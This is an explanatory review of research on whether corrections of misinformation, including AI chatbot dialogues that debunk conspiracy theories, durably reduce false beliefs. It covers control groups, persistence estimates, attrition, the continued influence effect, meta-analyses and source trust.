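# Do Corrections Delivered by AI Systems Reduce Belief in Misinformation Durably?

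## What counts as a correction that works, and one that lasts?

Misinformation is a false or misleading claim in circulation, whether or not anyone means to deceive. A correction is any message that a claim is false, with or without the reasons. Newspapers and fact-checking organisations publish corrections, doctors give them to patients, and psychologists have run many experiments on how much they change people's beliefs. Since 2024, researchers have also tested corrections that AI systems write, often in conversation with the person who holds the false belief.

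Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), an article from Harvard's journalism foundation, describes a participant in one such experiment who believed that aliens had recently appeared at a Miami shopping mall. The media had reported a fight among juveniles, but there was a video, and the police response seemed far too large for a fight. The participant rated the claim 78 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and then discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot offered mundane explanations, saying that police often arrive in force before they know what they face, that bright lights help them see, and that footage is easy to misread. After two rounds, the participant wrote, "Perhaps it was truly just an overblown altercation", and then rated the claim 12. The researchers asked participants to rate their claims again ten days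 and two months later.

One person's ratings cannot show that a correction worked or lasted, because nobody knows what that person would have answered without the conversation. This is true even if the rating falls from 78 to 12 and a third rating is also 12.

A conspiracy theory is a claim that powerful people secretly plotted an event. Some such claims are true, but the experiments use ones that the evidence contradicts. Debunking is correcting a claim after a person has encountered it, by arguing in detail why it is false. The chatbot in the Miami case ran on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text in reply to text. An AI dialogue is a live exchange of several turns in which an LLM answers the participant's own reasons for a belief.

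### From a rating to an effect

The Miami conversation comes from experiments with American adults reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described in their own words a conspiracy theory they found credible and gave their evidence for it. The LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, condensed the description into one sentence, the focal belief, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. This number is the belief rating. The researchers left out people who rated their own theory below 50. They randomly assigned 60% of the rest to discuss the focal belief with the AI and the other 40%, the control group, to chat with it about the American medical system, cats and dogs, or their experiences with firefighters. Then everyone rated the focal belief again.

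Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. If their ratings differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the only systematic explanation is that they had different conversations. The irrelevant chat gives the control group the same novelty and roughly the same effort.

The control group also guards against regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high or low measurements to be followed by ones closer to the average. Suppose someone's confidence in a claim averages around 55 but is 70 on some days and 40 on others. A study that admits only people above the midpoint will admit this person only on a high day, so their next rating will probably be lower with or without a correction. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), a methods article in epidemiology, the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is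 larger and when researchers follow up only people selected on their first score. Experiments on conspiracy believers select participants this way. They also tend to rely on a single question, which is often an unreliable measure, so *Correcting vaccine misinformation* used sets of several questions instead. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, complained that most social psychologists pay too little attention to the problem.

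Regression to the mean affects the control group as much as the treated group, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes it. In the first of the two main studies by Costello and colleagues, belief in the control group fell by only 1.04%, which suggests that regression within a single session was slight. The conversation between the two ratings lasted about eight minutes on average, so many participants probably remembered their first answer. Two months later they probably would not, so a control group matters even more in a follow-up survey of the same people.

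The arithmetic is easiest to see with invented numbers:

| Average belief rating (invented) | Before | Just after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 80 | 66 | 70 |
| Control group | 80 | 79 | 79 |
| Gap between the groups | 0 | 13 | 9 |

Belief in the treated group fell by 14 points, but it would have fallen by 1 point without the correction, so the correction's immediate effect is 13 points. Reports often give a percentage instead, which is easy to confuse with points. A 14-point fall is 17.5% for a group that started at 80 (14/80), but 28% for a group that started at 50. Costello and colleagues report their first result both as 16.8 points and as a 21.43% fall in the treated group. Only the points figure is net of the change in the control group, so neither figure converts directly into the other.

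Neither number gives the share of people who changed their minds. An average fall of 14 points could mean that everyone became slightly less sure, or that one person in five fell by 70 points, much as the Miami believer did, while the other four did not move. These outcomes are very different for anyone who hopes to talk people out of a belief, and telling them apart requires a separate count of the people who crossed the midpoint of the scale.

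To compare studies that use different scales, researchers compute an effect size, d, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual scores. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the invented example, the effect of 13 points would give a d of 0.65 if individual ratings had a spread of 20 points, and 1.3 if the spread were 10. Costello and colleagues found a d of 1.15 for their 16.8-point effect, which implies a spread of roughly 15 points. Starting ratings vary less when a study admits only believers. If d is calculated using that smaller spread, it rises even though people haven't changed their minds any more, so d values from studies of believers and studies of the general public are not quite comparable.

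### How much is left

Persistence is the share of the immediate effect remaining at follow-up. In the table, the gap between the groups was 13 points just after the correction and 9 points two months later, so 9/13, or 69%, of the effect persisted.

Persistence depends on the control group's ratings as well as the treated group's. Looking only at whether the treated group's ratings crept back up does little harm on the invented numbers, where that group kept 10 of its 14 points, or 71%. But if the control group had drifted down to 74 over the two months, perhaps because the story had left the news, the gap would be 4 points and persistence 31%, even though the treated group had given the same answers.

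Whether the groups still differ at follow-up and whether the gap between them has shrunk need separate tests. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) contains both, comparing the groups at each date and comparing how much each group's scores decayed over two weeks. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) gives a formula for the shrinkage, for an experiment that compared personalised AI dialogues about misconceptions with a textbook refutation and a neutral chat. The formula subtracts the comparison group's change between the two later ratings from the treated group's change over the same period. In the table, that is (70 − 66) − (79 − 79) = 4 points lost. A correction can easily pass the test at follow-up after losing a third of its effect, and a study that finds no statistically significant shrinkage may have had too few people to detect it.

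Researchers estimate persistence in two main ways. The group comparison, used in the table, compares the average at follow-up for everyone assigned to the correction with the average for everyone in the control group. Because assignment is random, the difference estimates the correction's causal effect on beliefs two months later. This method also picks up "sleeper effects", differences that appear only later. But as effects shrink and participants drop out, the comparison loses statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, so it can miss a small effect that remains.

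Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, used a regression on individual changes instead. Write t0 for a participant's rating before the conversation, t1 for the rating just after and t2 for the rating at follow-up. The model is

(t2 − t0) = b0 + b1 × (t1 − t0) + b2 × t0

and the number of interest is b1, the fraction of a person's immediate change that remains at follow-up. If nobody's change decays, b1 is 1; if all of it vanishes, b1 is 0. Someone who fell by 30 points and still stood 21 points below the starting rating two months later would fit a b1 of 0.7. The term with t0 is there because the starting rating enters both changes, which could otherwise produce a relationship out of nothing.

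The regression has more statistical power because it uses how far each person moved. Someone who did not move during the conversation has no change that could persist, and adds only noise to a group comparison. Lin and colleagues simulated 400 combinations of sample size, effect and decay. The group comparison found a significant effect at follow-up in 41% of them, and the regression did in 85%. Their real data show the same pattern. After chatbots had argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election, the regression estimated persistence at 34% more than a month later. The group comparison gave a similar estimate of 26%, but the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), among others, has since used the method.

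However, b1 is not a causal estimate. The researchers randomised who got the conversation but not how far each person moved, and people who move a lot may differ from people who do not. Suppose a participant rereads the AI's one-sentence summary, decides that it overstates their view, lowers the rating by 20 points, and gives the same lower rating two months later. The correction did not cause this change, but the regression counts it as persistence. In a group comparison, such people turn up equally in both groups and cancel out. Careless answers instead lower b1, because a slip of the slider at t1 creates an immediate "change" that is gone by t2.

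Lin and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it minor, because only about eight minutes separated t0 from t1 and few outside influences could have changed a view in that time. That is reasonable for influences such as news and friends, but it does not rule out effects of rereading the summary or of anything else about the second rating itself. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, call the coefficient "not a causal effect per se" and treat it as suggestive, which seems right. The regression adds precision where the two methods agree, but the case for persistence is weaker when only the regression finds an effect.

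Attrition, or drop-out between surveys, can spoil both. The review *Participant and trial characteristics reported in predictive analyses of trial attrition* reports that publicly funded randomised trials usually lose up to 12% of participants, though some have lost as many as 70%. Losing people at random only makes the results less precise. Attrition biases the results when the people who leave differ from those who stay, and the bias is worst when the treatment itself drives people away, because the remaining groups are then no longer alike.

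If one in five treated participants in the invented table started at 90, never changed their belief, and skipped the follow-up out of irritation, the rest of the treated group would average 65 at follow-up instead of 70. The gap would appear to be 14 points, larger than the immediate effect, and the correction would seem to have grown stronger over time. The regression is biased in a similar way if people who have slid back to their old belief are the ones who drop out, because the beliefs of those who return look more stable than the full group's were.

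A common check is to enter absent participants' starting rating as their follow-up rating, which assumes the correction had no lasting effect on them. In the example, this puts the 90s back and restores the true gap of 9 points. When Lin and colleagues did this for the 16% of their participants who had not returned, persistence fell from 34% to 25%. Other teams give more weight to returners who resemble the people who left, or compute Lee bounds. To compute Lee bounds, they discard the most extreme ratings from the group that lost fewer people until both groups have kept the same share, then check how far the effect could move.

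### Less belief, better judgement, changed attitudes, changed behaviour

So far "works" has meant that people believe the false claim less, but a correction could achieve that by making people doubt everything. Suppose ratings of false claims fall from 60 to 50 and ratings of true claims fall from 80 to 70 (invented numbers again). People believe falsehoods less, but they are no better at telling true claims from false ones, because the gap between the ratings is still 20 points. That gap measures discernment, the ability to rate true claims as more credible than false ones. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend judging interventions by discernment.

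Discernment scores can also mislead at follow-up if the test reuses claims from the first session. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study of chatbot fact-checking in three countries, the apparent benefit among American participants a week later came from claims they had already seen in the first session. Every group improved on those claims, including the control group.

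Attitudes can stay the same when beliefs change. Someone can accept that a story about refugees is false and still oppose admitting them, so the refugee study measured support for refugees rather than belief in any particular claim. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) makes the general point that an intervention may change one kind of outcome but not another.

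Behaviour is the hardest outcome to measure. Costello and colleagues asked participants whether they would unfollow social media accounts that promote the focal belief, argue with people who hold it, or join a protest in its support. Those are stated intentions, which people need not act on. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment that gave participants a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it they donated to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser. That experiment tested persuasion in general, not the correction of a false belief. Few experiments on corrections have measured what people do outside the survey, so most of the evidence on whether corrections last concerns belief ratings.

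## How far do ordinary corrections reduce false beliefs, and how fast does the effect fade?

People who have read a correction and can repeat it when asked often keep reasoning as if they had never seen it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Its best-known demonstration is a set of experiments about a fire in a stationery warehouse.

### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, adapted a story about a fire from a 1988 study. Their longer set of experiments, published in 1994, is now the usual reference. In the 1993 study, 61 students read 13 short messages from a fictional investigation. They learned that a short circuit in a closet had probably started the fire, and then that the police had reports of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders in the closet. Later messages described oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes,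 all of which paint and gas would explain. For one group, the eleventh message withdrew the police report and said the closet had been empty. After ten minutes on another task, the students answered ten questions that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

Students who had read the correction gave an average of 3.40 answers that blamed the paint, the gas or careless storage, compared with 3.88 among students who had read no correction. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, even though 80% of the students who received the correction could recall it. When the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1% of all participants named the paint and gas. Indirect questions can therefore detect an influence that a direct question misses. Studies of fact-checks and chatbots may miss this influence because they mostly ask people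 directly how true they think a claim is.

Another group read about the same paint and gas cylinders, but as goods sold in a shop across the street. Four in five of these students remembered what the shop sold, yet the group averaged only 1.13 answers of this kind. Having paint and gas in mind was not enough to make people blame them for the fire.

Johnson and Seifert then ran a second experiment with 81 students. Some learned only that the closet had been empty. Others also learned that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and emptied steel drums, which pointed to arson. A control group read about the rags and drums but never about paint or gas in the closet.

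| Average number per student | Answers blaming paint, gas or carelessness | Answers pointing to arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read about the paint, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Learned that the closet was empty | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Learned that it was empty, and of the arson evidence | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Read only about the arson evidence | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

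The plain correction had almost no effect, although 95% of the students who read it remembered it. The correction that came with an alternative cause removed most of the misinformation's influence on inferences, bringing the average to within half an answer of that of students who had never heard of the paint. But these students still mentioned paint or gas about as often as students who had read no correction (last column).

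The groups had only about 20 students each, and later studies have found plain corrections more effective. In experiments of this type, a plain correction typically halves the number of references to the false claim.

### A gap in the story, or a memory without its label

One explanation, called the model-updating account, is that readers build a situation model, a mental picture of the event that combines the facts with their own inferences about causes. Paint and gas explain all of the smoke, explosions and fumes. If readers learn only that the closet was empty, they have no cause for these effects, so they keep using the discredited one. An alternative explanation such as arson helps because it fills that gap.

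According to the retrieval-failure account, both a claim and its correction stay in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically, whereas recalling that it was false takes effort. Familiarity makes this worse because repeated statements are easier to process and people therefore tend to judge them truer (the illusory truth effect). Since a correction usually has to repeat the claim, it may make the claim more familiar.

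Both accounts can be true, but they predict different timing. A gap in the story should weaken a correction within minutes, whereas familiarity should weaken it slowly, as people forget the correction's details but still feel they have heard the claim.

Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran the warehouse story online and added a group that earlier experiments had lacked. These participants read about the paint only in the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty. They had no chance to build a story around the paint, so they had no gap to fill. Yet they referred to the paint about as often as people who had read the claim early on and the correction later. This result favours the memory account, since people seem to have searched their memory for possible causes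 and recalled the paint without recalling that it was not there.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) found evidence for the other side. Its 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish, that a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and later that nothing incriminated the company. The researchers interrupted the story to question participants about their understanding of events, once after the accusation and once after the retraction. They also varied whether each statement came from a credible journalist or a less credible blogger, and whether participants learned the source before or after reading the statement.

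Credibility changed the final judgements only when participants knew about it before they read the statement. If continued influence arose purely from a failure to retrieve the correction, learning about the source later should also have helped, because participants still had that information when they made their judgements. When they knew in advance, their understanding of the story just after the retraction accounted for all of the accuser's influence on the final judgements and part of the retractor's. This is good evidence that some of the continued influence arises while people are reading. However, Hey and colleagues report effects that the model-updating account alone could not explain, and their experiment was not designed to show how beliefs change over several weeks.

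The benefit of adding an alternative explanation to a correction is less certain than its reputation suggests. In Connor Desai and Reimers's first experiment, 78 people typed their own answers, and corrections with and without an alternative both reduced references to the paint. The evidence on whether the two differed was inconclusive, leaning slightly towards no difference. In a parallel experiment, 75 people divided points between ready-made answers, and only the correction with an alternative had a significant effect. The evidence moderately favoured it over the plain correction, although the conventional significance test did not detect a difference between them. With 20 to 25 people in each correction group, results like these will vary a lot by chance.

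### What the averages measure

Meta-analyses have produced answers that look very different, largely because they measure different things, even though pooling many experiments should make their results steadier than those of any single experiment.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure how much misinformation still influences people after a correction. The remaining influence was small but statistically significant (r = −0.05, p = 0.045, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.1), so corrections in these studies removed most of the misinformation's effect, but not all of it.

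Walter and Tukachinsky's findings on when corrections work better or worse fit both explanations of continued influence. Coherent corrections worked better, as the model-updating account predicts. Corrections worked less well when people had encountered the misinformation several times or when time had passed before the correction, which fits the idea that familiarity matters. The source of the message and the audience's worldview also made a difference.

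Corrections appeared to work much less well for science. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin reported that attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation, on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, were "on average, not successful". The current version, which corrects their original calculations, covers 75 studies and 245 effect sizes and gives an average d of 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). Papers citing the original version put its sample at 60,861 people.

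In *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on a research methods blog, Simmons (2025) objected that this average combines what corrections achieve with what they fail to achieve. Chan and Albarracin had measured two effects. The correction effect is the difference between people who saw only the misinformation and people who also saw the correction. The misinformation-persistence effect is the difference between corrected people and people who never saw the misinformation. It does not measure how long a correction's effect lasts. They gave the second effect a minus sign, pooled it with the first, and called the result the debunking effect.

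Simmons gives the analogy of a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Counting the loss as +5 and the shortfall as −5 gives an average of zero, even though the diet partly worked.

Let M be the amount by which misinformation raises belief, C the part that the correction removes and R the part that remains, so that M = C + R. If the analysis gives both effects equal weight, their average is (C − R)/2. An average of zero therefore means the correction removed half of what the misinformation added. If the correction had removed nothing, the average would be negative, at −M/2.

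Chan and Albarracin separately estimate the effect of corrections (C) at d = 0.39 and the effect of misinformation that remains after correction (R) at d = 0.34. These estimates imply that corrections removed 0.39/(0.39 + 0.34), or about 53%, of the misinformation's effect. This figure is rough because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, so the two estimates come largely from different studies. A d of 0.39 would be about 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points.

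Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They reviewed 52 papers and estimated that 35% cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, checked the same papers and counted only six, or about 12%.

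They defended the method by saying that they had set out to study what makes corrections more or less effective, and had never claimed that corrections do nothing. Pooling also let them use experiments that had measured only one of the two effects. The two sets of results appeared to have opposite publication biases, since one seemed to be missing studies finding that corrections fail, and the other seemed to be missing studies finding that little misinformation remains. Combining them made the overall distribution more symmetrical.

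This is a reason to suspect that both 0.39 and 0.34 are too high, but combining them still does not measure whether corrections work. In their response to Simmons, Chan and Albarracín also denied having "averaged" the effects, because they had used a multivariate method. Simmons had already calculated the simple average, 0.114, which is close to the 0.110 from their method. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results from the original data and code but found discrepancies when they varied the analysis.

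Simmons is right about what the number means. He also advises against citing even his separate averages, because the studies differ so much. Still, the evidence seems to show that corrections undo about half of the effect of misinformation soon after people encounter it. It does not support the conclusion that correcting false beliefs about science is futile.

Belief in conspiracy theories seems harder to reduce. In *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Stasielowicz pooled 273 effect sizes from 56 samples with 27,996 participants and found an average of g = 0.16 (plausible range 0.12 to 0.20), where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples. An earlier systematic review, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), covered 25 studies with 7,179 participants and judged most of the interventions ineffective.

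The figure of 0.16 covers both corrections and attempts to teach people general scepticism, which do worse than direct fact-checking. Stasielowicz estimates that the effect could exceed 0.3 if interventions combined several good practices, such as checking specific claims, tailoring the content to the belief and measuring beliefs with more than one item. The 0.16 figure is also not directly comparable with the much larger d that Costello and colleagues found among committed believers.

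The quality of the evidence is poor. Stasielowicz rated 82% of the studies at high risk of bias. Dolan (2026) explains one reason in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*. Participants can usually guess the purpose of a study that presents arguments against a conspiracy theory, so they may give the answers they think the researchers want. Many studies were also too small to detect modest effects reliably, which can inflate the published estimates. The vast majority measured beliefs only immediately after the intervention.

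### What is left after days and weeks

Briony Swire, Ullrich Ecker and Stephan Lewandowsky (2017), in *The role of familiarity in correcting inaccurate information*, studied how corrected beliefs return. Participants rated their belief in a mix of true and false statements whose truth was not obvious. The researchers then confirmed the facts and refuted the myths, with either a brief or a more detailed explanation, and asked for new ratings immediately or up to three weeks later. Belief in the myths fell after the refutation, then gradually rose again.

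Over one week, confirming a fact changed beliefs more lastingly than refuting a myth. The familiarity explanation predicts this difference because a lingering sense of having heard a statement before makes it seem true, even if it was refuted. If people were only forgetting what the researchers had told them, both kinds of change should fade at the same rate. The difference did not appear over three weeks, however, so the evidence for familiarity is suggestive but not decisive. Adults over 65 were worse than younger people at holding on to the belief that a myth was false.

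Studies of political fact-checks have followed larger samples for longer. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, including two that they tested in all four countries. On average, the fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still apparent more than two weeks later.

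In the same experiments, exposure to the misinformation raised belief by less than 0.07 points, so the fact-checks must have mostly reduced beliefs that participants already held. In the warehouse experiments, by contrast, researchers plant a false claim and then try to remove it. Reducing existing beliefs is much closer to the situation of someone who has believed a conspiracy theory for years.

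Alexander Coppock and co-authors (2023) ran eight panel experiments, which survey the same people repeatedly, during the 2020 American election. They reported that 66% of the effect of fact-checks on beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. Both figures were wrong, though other researchers could easily have taken them as the standard for how fast corrections fade.

*Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lists 18 corrections to the article and puts the number of participants at 17,629. After one week, 48.9% of the effect of factual corrections remained. After more than two weeks, 34.3% remained, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The article's original percentages were left over from an earlier analysis. Its only statistical support for an effect at two weeks came from a copy-and-paste error that made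 the code for the third survey analyse answers from the second.

The 95% interval for the share of the effect remaining after more than two weeks runs from −7% to 76%, which is compatible with no lasting effect and with three quarters of the effect surviving. The researchers followed only six issues for that long. Five of the corrections had a detectable effect at the start, and only one still did at the end. That correction concerned the claim that Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children from their parents, and its effect had barely faded. Two of the other five estimates pointed in the wrong direction.

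So the 34.3% average probably describes none of the six corrections well. The errata's conclusion that one correction lasted and the others did not is slightly too strong, because with so much uncertainty, an effect that is no longer detectable may be small rather than absent. The one-week estimate is much sounder, and a loss of about half the effect in a week is the best single figure for ordinary political fact-checks.

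Fact-checks changed attitudes little, even at first. After correction of another coding error, the estimated change in people's feelings about the politicians and institutions concerned was 0.80 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale for rating how warmly they regard someone or something. The effect on factual beliefs was about thirteen times as large.

In *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions in the United States, Great Britain and Canada*, John Carey and co-authors (2022) found that fact-checks reduced the false beliefs they targeted, especially among the groups most vulnerable to those beliefs, but had minimal effects on related beliefs. In later surveys of the same people, the reductions had disappeared, even among people who had seen fact-checks repeatedly.

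The studies differ in too many ways for a firm explanation of why most effects lasted for two weeks in one set of countries and vanished in another. COVID-19 claims circulated widely during the pandemic, so participants may have kept hearing them after the experiment, which would make the claims more familiar and could supply new arguments for them. The control groups may also have learned the truth from the news. Whether a faded effect is still "apparent" also depends heavily on how large it was at first and how many people returned for the follow-up.

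### What makes a correction last

Most experiments on how to write a better correction test people minutes after they see it. They show which corrections work best at first, but a larger initial effect could fade just as quickly. Much less evidence exists on how long the effects last.

The evidence is strongest for detail. In an experiment by Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky that measured beliefs after a delay, more detailed explanations produced more sustained change. Chan and Albarracin's meta-analysis also associated detailed corrections with larger effects, although the studies it compared differed in other ways. How the details are arranged seems to matter much less. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) bases its conclusion on four experiments comparing formats.

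Offering an alternative explanation has good theoretical support and helped in the warehouse experiments. Stasielowicz likewise found that interventions against conspiracy theories tended to work better when they offered another account of the event. But Johnson and Seifert questioned their students after a ten-minute break, and Connor Desai and Reimers questioned theirs immediately after the story, so these experiments don't show whether an alternative slows the return of a false belief over weeks. It might, because someone who remembers that arsonists burned down the warehouse no longer needs to remember that a report about paint was wrong.

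Remembering a correction appears to be necessary but not sufficient for it to work. The students who learned only that the closet was empty almost all remembered this, but still blamed the paint. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) describes the same pattern and reports that a detailed advance warning about how discredited information continues to affect reasoning reduced its influence but did not remove it.

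Over longer periods, forgetting seems to matter more. Briony Swire-Thompson and co-authors (2023), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, tested people immediately after corrections and again a month later. Memory for the corrections accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how far beliefs slid back. This is a correlation, and people who never really accepted a correction may also be less likely to remember it. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025, *Memory and Cognition*) examines the roles of correction format and of recognising corrections in how long corrected beliefs about news headlines last.

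The evidence that repeating a correction makes its effect last is weak, though repetition should help if the effect fades because people forget. Repetition does help misinformation, since Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well against claims people have met several times. The COVID-19 study tested repeated fact-checks directly, and they did not produce lasting change. That is one study of an unusually contentious subject, so reminders might still work elsewhere, for instance if they arrived just as people were beginning to forget.

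Repeating the false claim in a correction does not seem to carry the risk that the familiarity explanation suggests. Connor Desai and Reimers cite experiments in which corrections that restated the misinformation reduced its influence more than corrections that did not, perhaps because people could see exactly which belief to drop.

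## Do source trust and party loyalty decide whether a correction is accepted?

In the warehouse-fire experiments, the police issued the correction, and readers had no obvious reason to doubt them. But many real corrections come from a source the believer distrusts, such as a political opponent or a company denying its own wrongdoing.

Psychologists divide a source's credibility into expertise, the ability to give accurate information, and trustworthiness, the willingness to say what one believes to be true. For example, a company's chemist may know what the factory put into the river but have reason to hide it.

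### Honest sources and expert sources

Jimmeka Guillory and Lisa Geraci (2013) had participants read that someone had seen a politician accept a bribe, and then that this was untrue. The denial worked better when it came from a credible source. When they varied either trustworthiness or expertise while holding the other at a moderate level, only trustworthiness made a difference. In an earlier study, they asked participants why they thought someone had issued a correction. Most assumed that it fixed a mistake, but a substantial minority suspected a cover-up, and those people relied more on the original claim.

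The experts in the bribery story included the politician himself and his campaign manager. Ecker and Antonio (2021) objected in *Can you believe it?* that such people are involved in the events rather than skilled at judging them. They wrote new stories, including one about a mining company said to have polluted a river, and varied the training or honesty of the people who denied each claim. Fifty-three students read the stories and answered questions that measured, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much they still relied on the false claim.

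Without a correction, the average was 5.31. Corrections from untrustworthy sources left it at 5.04 when the source was inexpert and 5.19 when the source was expert, neither reliably different from 5.31. Corrections from trustworthy sources lowered it to 4.37 and 4.33. Expertise had no detectable effect.

Their second experiment, with 68 students, did not repeat this result, because none of the corrections worked, whoever gave them. Ecker and Antonio suspect that asking participants to rate the credibility of every message as they read it made them especially sceptical of the corrections. *Vaccination against misinformation* also reports that trustworthy sources did no better than expert ones. Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis found that the credibility of whoever spread the misinformation mattered a lot, but the credibility of whoever corrected it had no significant effect. Hey and colleagues,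 however, had found in two earlier experiments that the credibility of each mattered about equally. Readers often pay little attention to sources, which may be why the results are so uneven.

Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, suggested that expertise had not mattered because the experts had something to gain. They used the warehouse fire again, this time with a correction from a police investigator who had either 20 years' experience or less than a year. In some versions he also owned a lot of stock in the company whose warehouse had burned down. Participants found the correction more believable when the investigator was experienced, but only if he owned no stock.

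A second study, with 353 students, also varied his reputation for honesty. Expertise again mattered only when he had no financial interest, and even then honesty had nearly twice as much effect on how believable the correction was. Trustworthiness therefore seems to matter more than expertise, though by less than the bribery experiments suggested, and expertise seems to matter when people see no motive to deceive.

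### When distrust is reasonable

Suppose that someone is 80% sure of a claim, which is odds of 4 to 1, and then hears a source deny it. How far should the belief fall? Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the answer depends on how likely this source would be to deny the claim if it were true and if it were false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a denial if the claim is true) / (chance of a denial if the claim is false)

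A trusted fact-checker might deny 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. The odds become 4 × 10/90 = 0.44, which is a belief of 31%. The same denial has very different effects when the believer has another opinion of the source:

| How the believer sees the source (invented numbers) | Denies the claim if it is false | Denies the claim if it is true | Belief after the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
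| Honest and well informed | 90% | 10% | 31% |
| Denies most things that hurt its side | 90% | 70% | 76% |
| Has no idea either way | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Denies mainly what it needs to hide | 60% | 90% | 86% |
| Hardly ever contradicts its own side, which spreads the claim | 30% | 3% | 29% |

All five believers start at 80%, hear the same words and reason correctly, so a small change in belief does not prove bias. Ecker and Antonio cite researchers who make this argument about the continued influence effect, saying it can be rational to keep relying on a claim after a correction if the original source seems much more credible than the person denying it.

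The table also suggests why trustworthiness might matter more than expertise. A denial from an ignorant source is at worst uninformative and leaves the belief at 80%, but one from a deceitful source can be a reason to believe the claim more. Participants who suspected a cover-up seem to have taken the denial that way.

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence more harshly when it contradicts what one wants to believe. In a 1979 study, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed research. Each side found the studies that agreed with it more convincing, and the two sides ended up further apart. But someone with good grounds for an opinion has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts it, so the harsher judgments don't clearly prove motivated reasoning. It would be better evidence if people discounted a source more than their prior trust in it implies,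 or trusted the same source less when its claims were unwelcome. Even someone who updates their beliefs in a perfectly Bayesian way may distrust fact-checkers because a party leader told them to.

But distrust does not fully explain why misinformation keeps influencing people after a correction. In Ecker and Antonio's second experiment, 23 students gave a correction from a trustworthy source the highest possible credibility rating. Their reliance on the false claim still averaged 4.83, compared with 3.13 for stories that had never contained the claim.

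### Warning labels and unlikely allies

Fact-checkers' warning labels still influence people who say they distrust fact-checkers. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, asked 1,000 people how much they trusted professional fact-checkers. Republicans trusted them less than Democrats did. According to MIT Sloan's press release on the research, *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), trust was lower still among Republicans who knew more about how news is produced or scored higher on a reasoning test.

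Martel and Rand pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans, who saw a mix of true and false headlines. The treated groups saw warnings similar to Facebook's on most of the false headlines. In ten experiments, participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and in the other eleven they said whether they would share them. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

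Distrust roughly halved the effect of warning labels on belief. Labels rely heavily on trust because they give a verdict with little or no argument.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) lists several possible reasons why labels work even on people who say they distrust fact-checkers. These people may think fact-checkers are competent but choose unfairly what to check, in which case they could still reasonably accept a particular verdict. Some Republicans may report distrust out of party loyalty, because their leaders criticise fact-checking. Or the label may prompt people to look harder at the headline and notice other signs that it is false. The experiments do not show which explanation is right. Participants also rated headlines with the labels in view, so the results do not show what they believed a week later.

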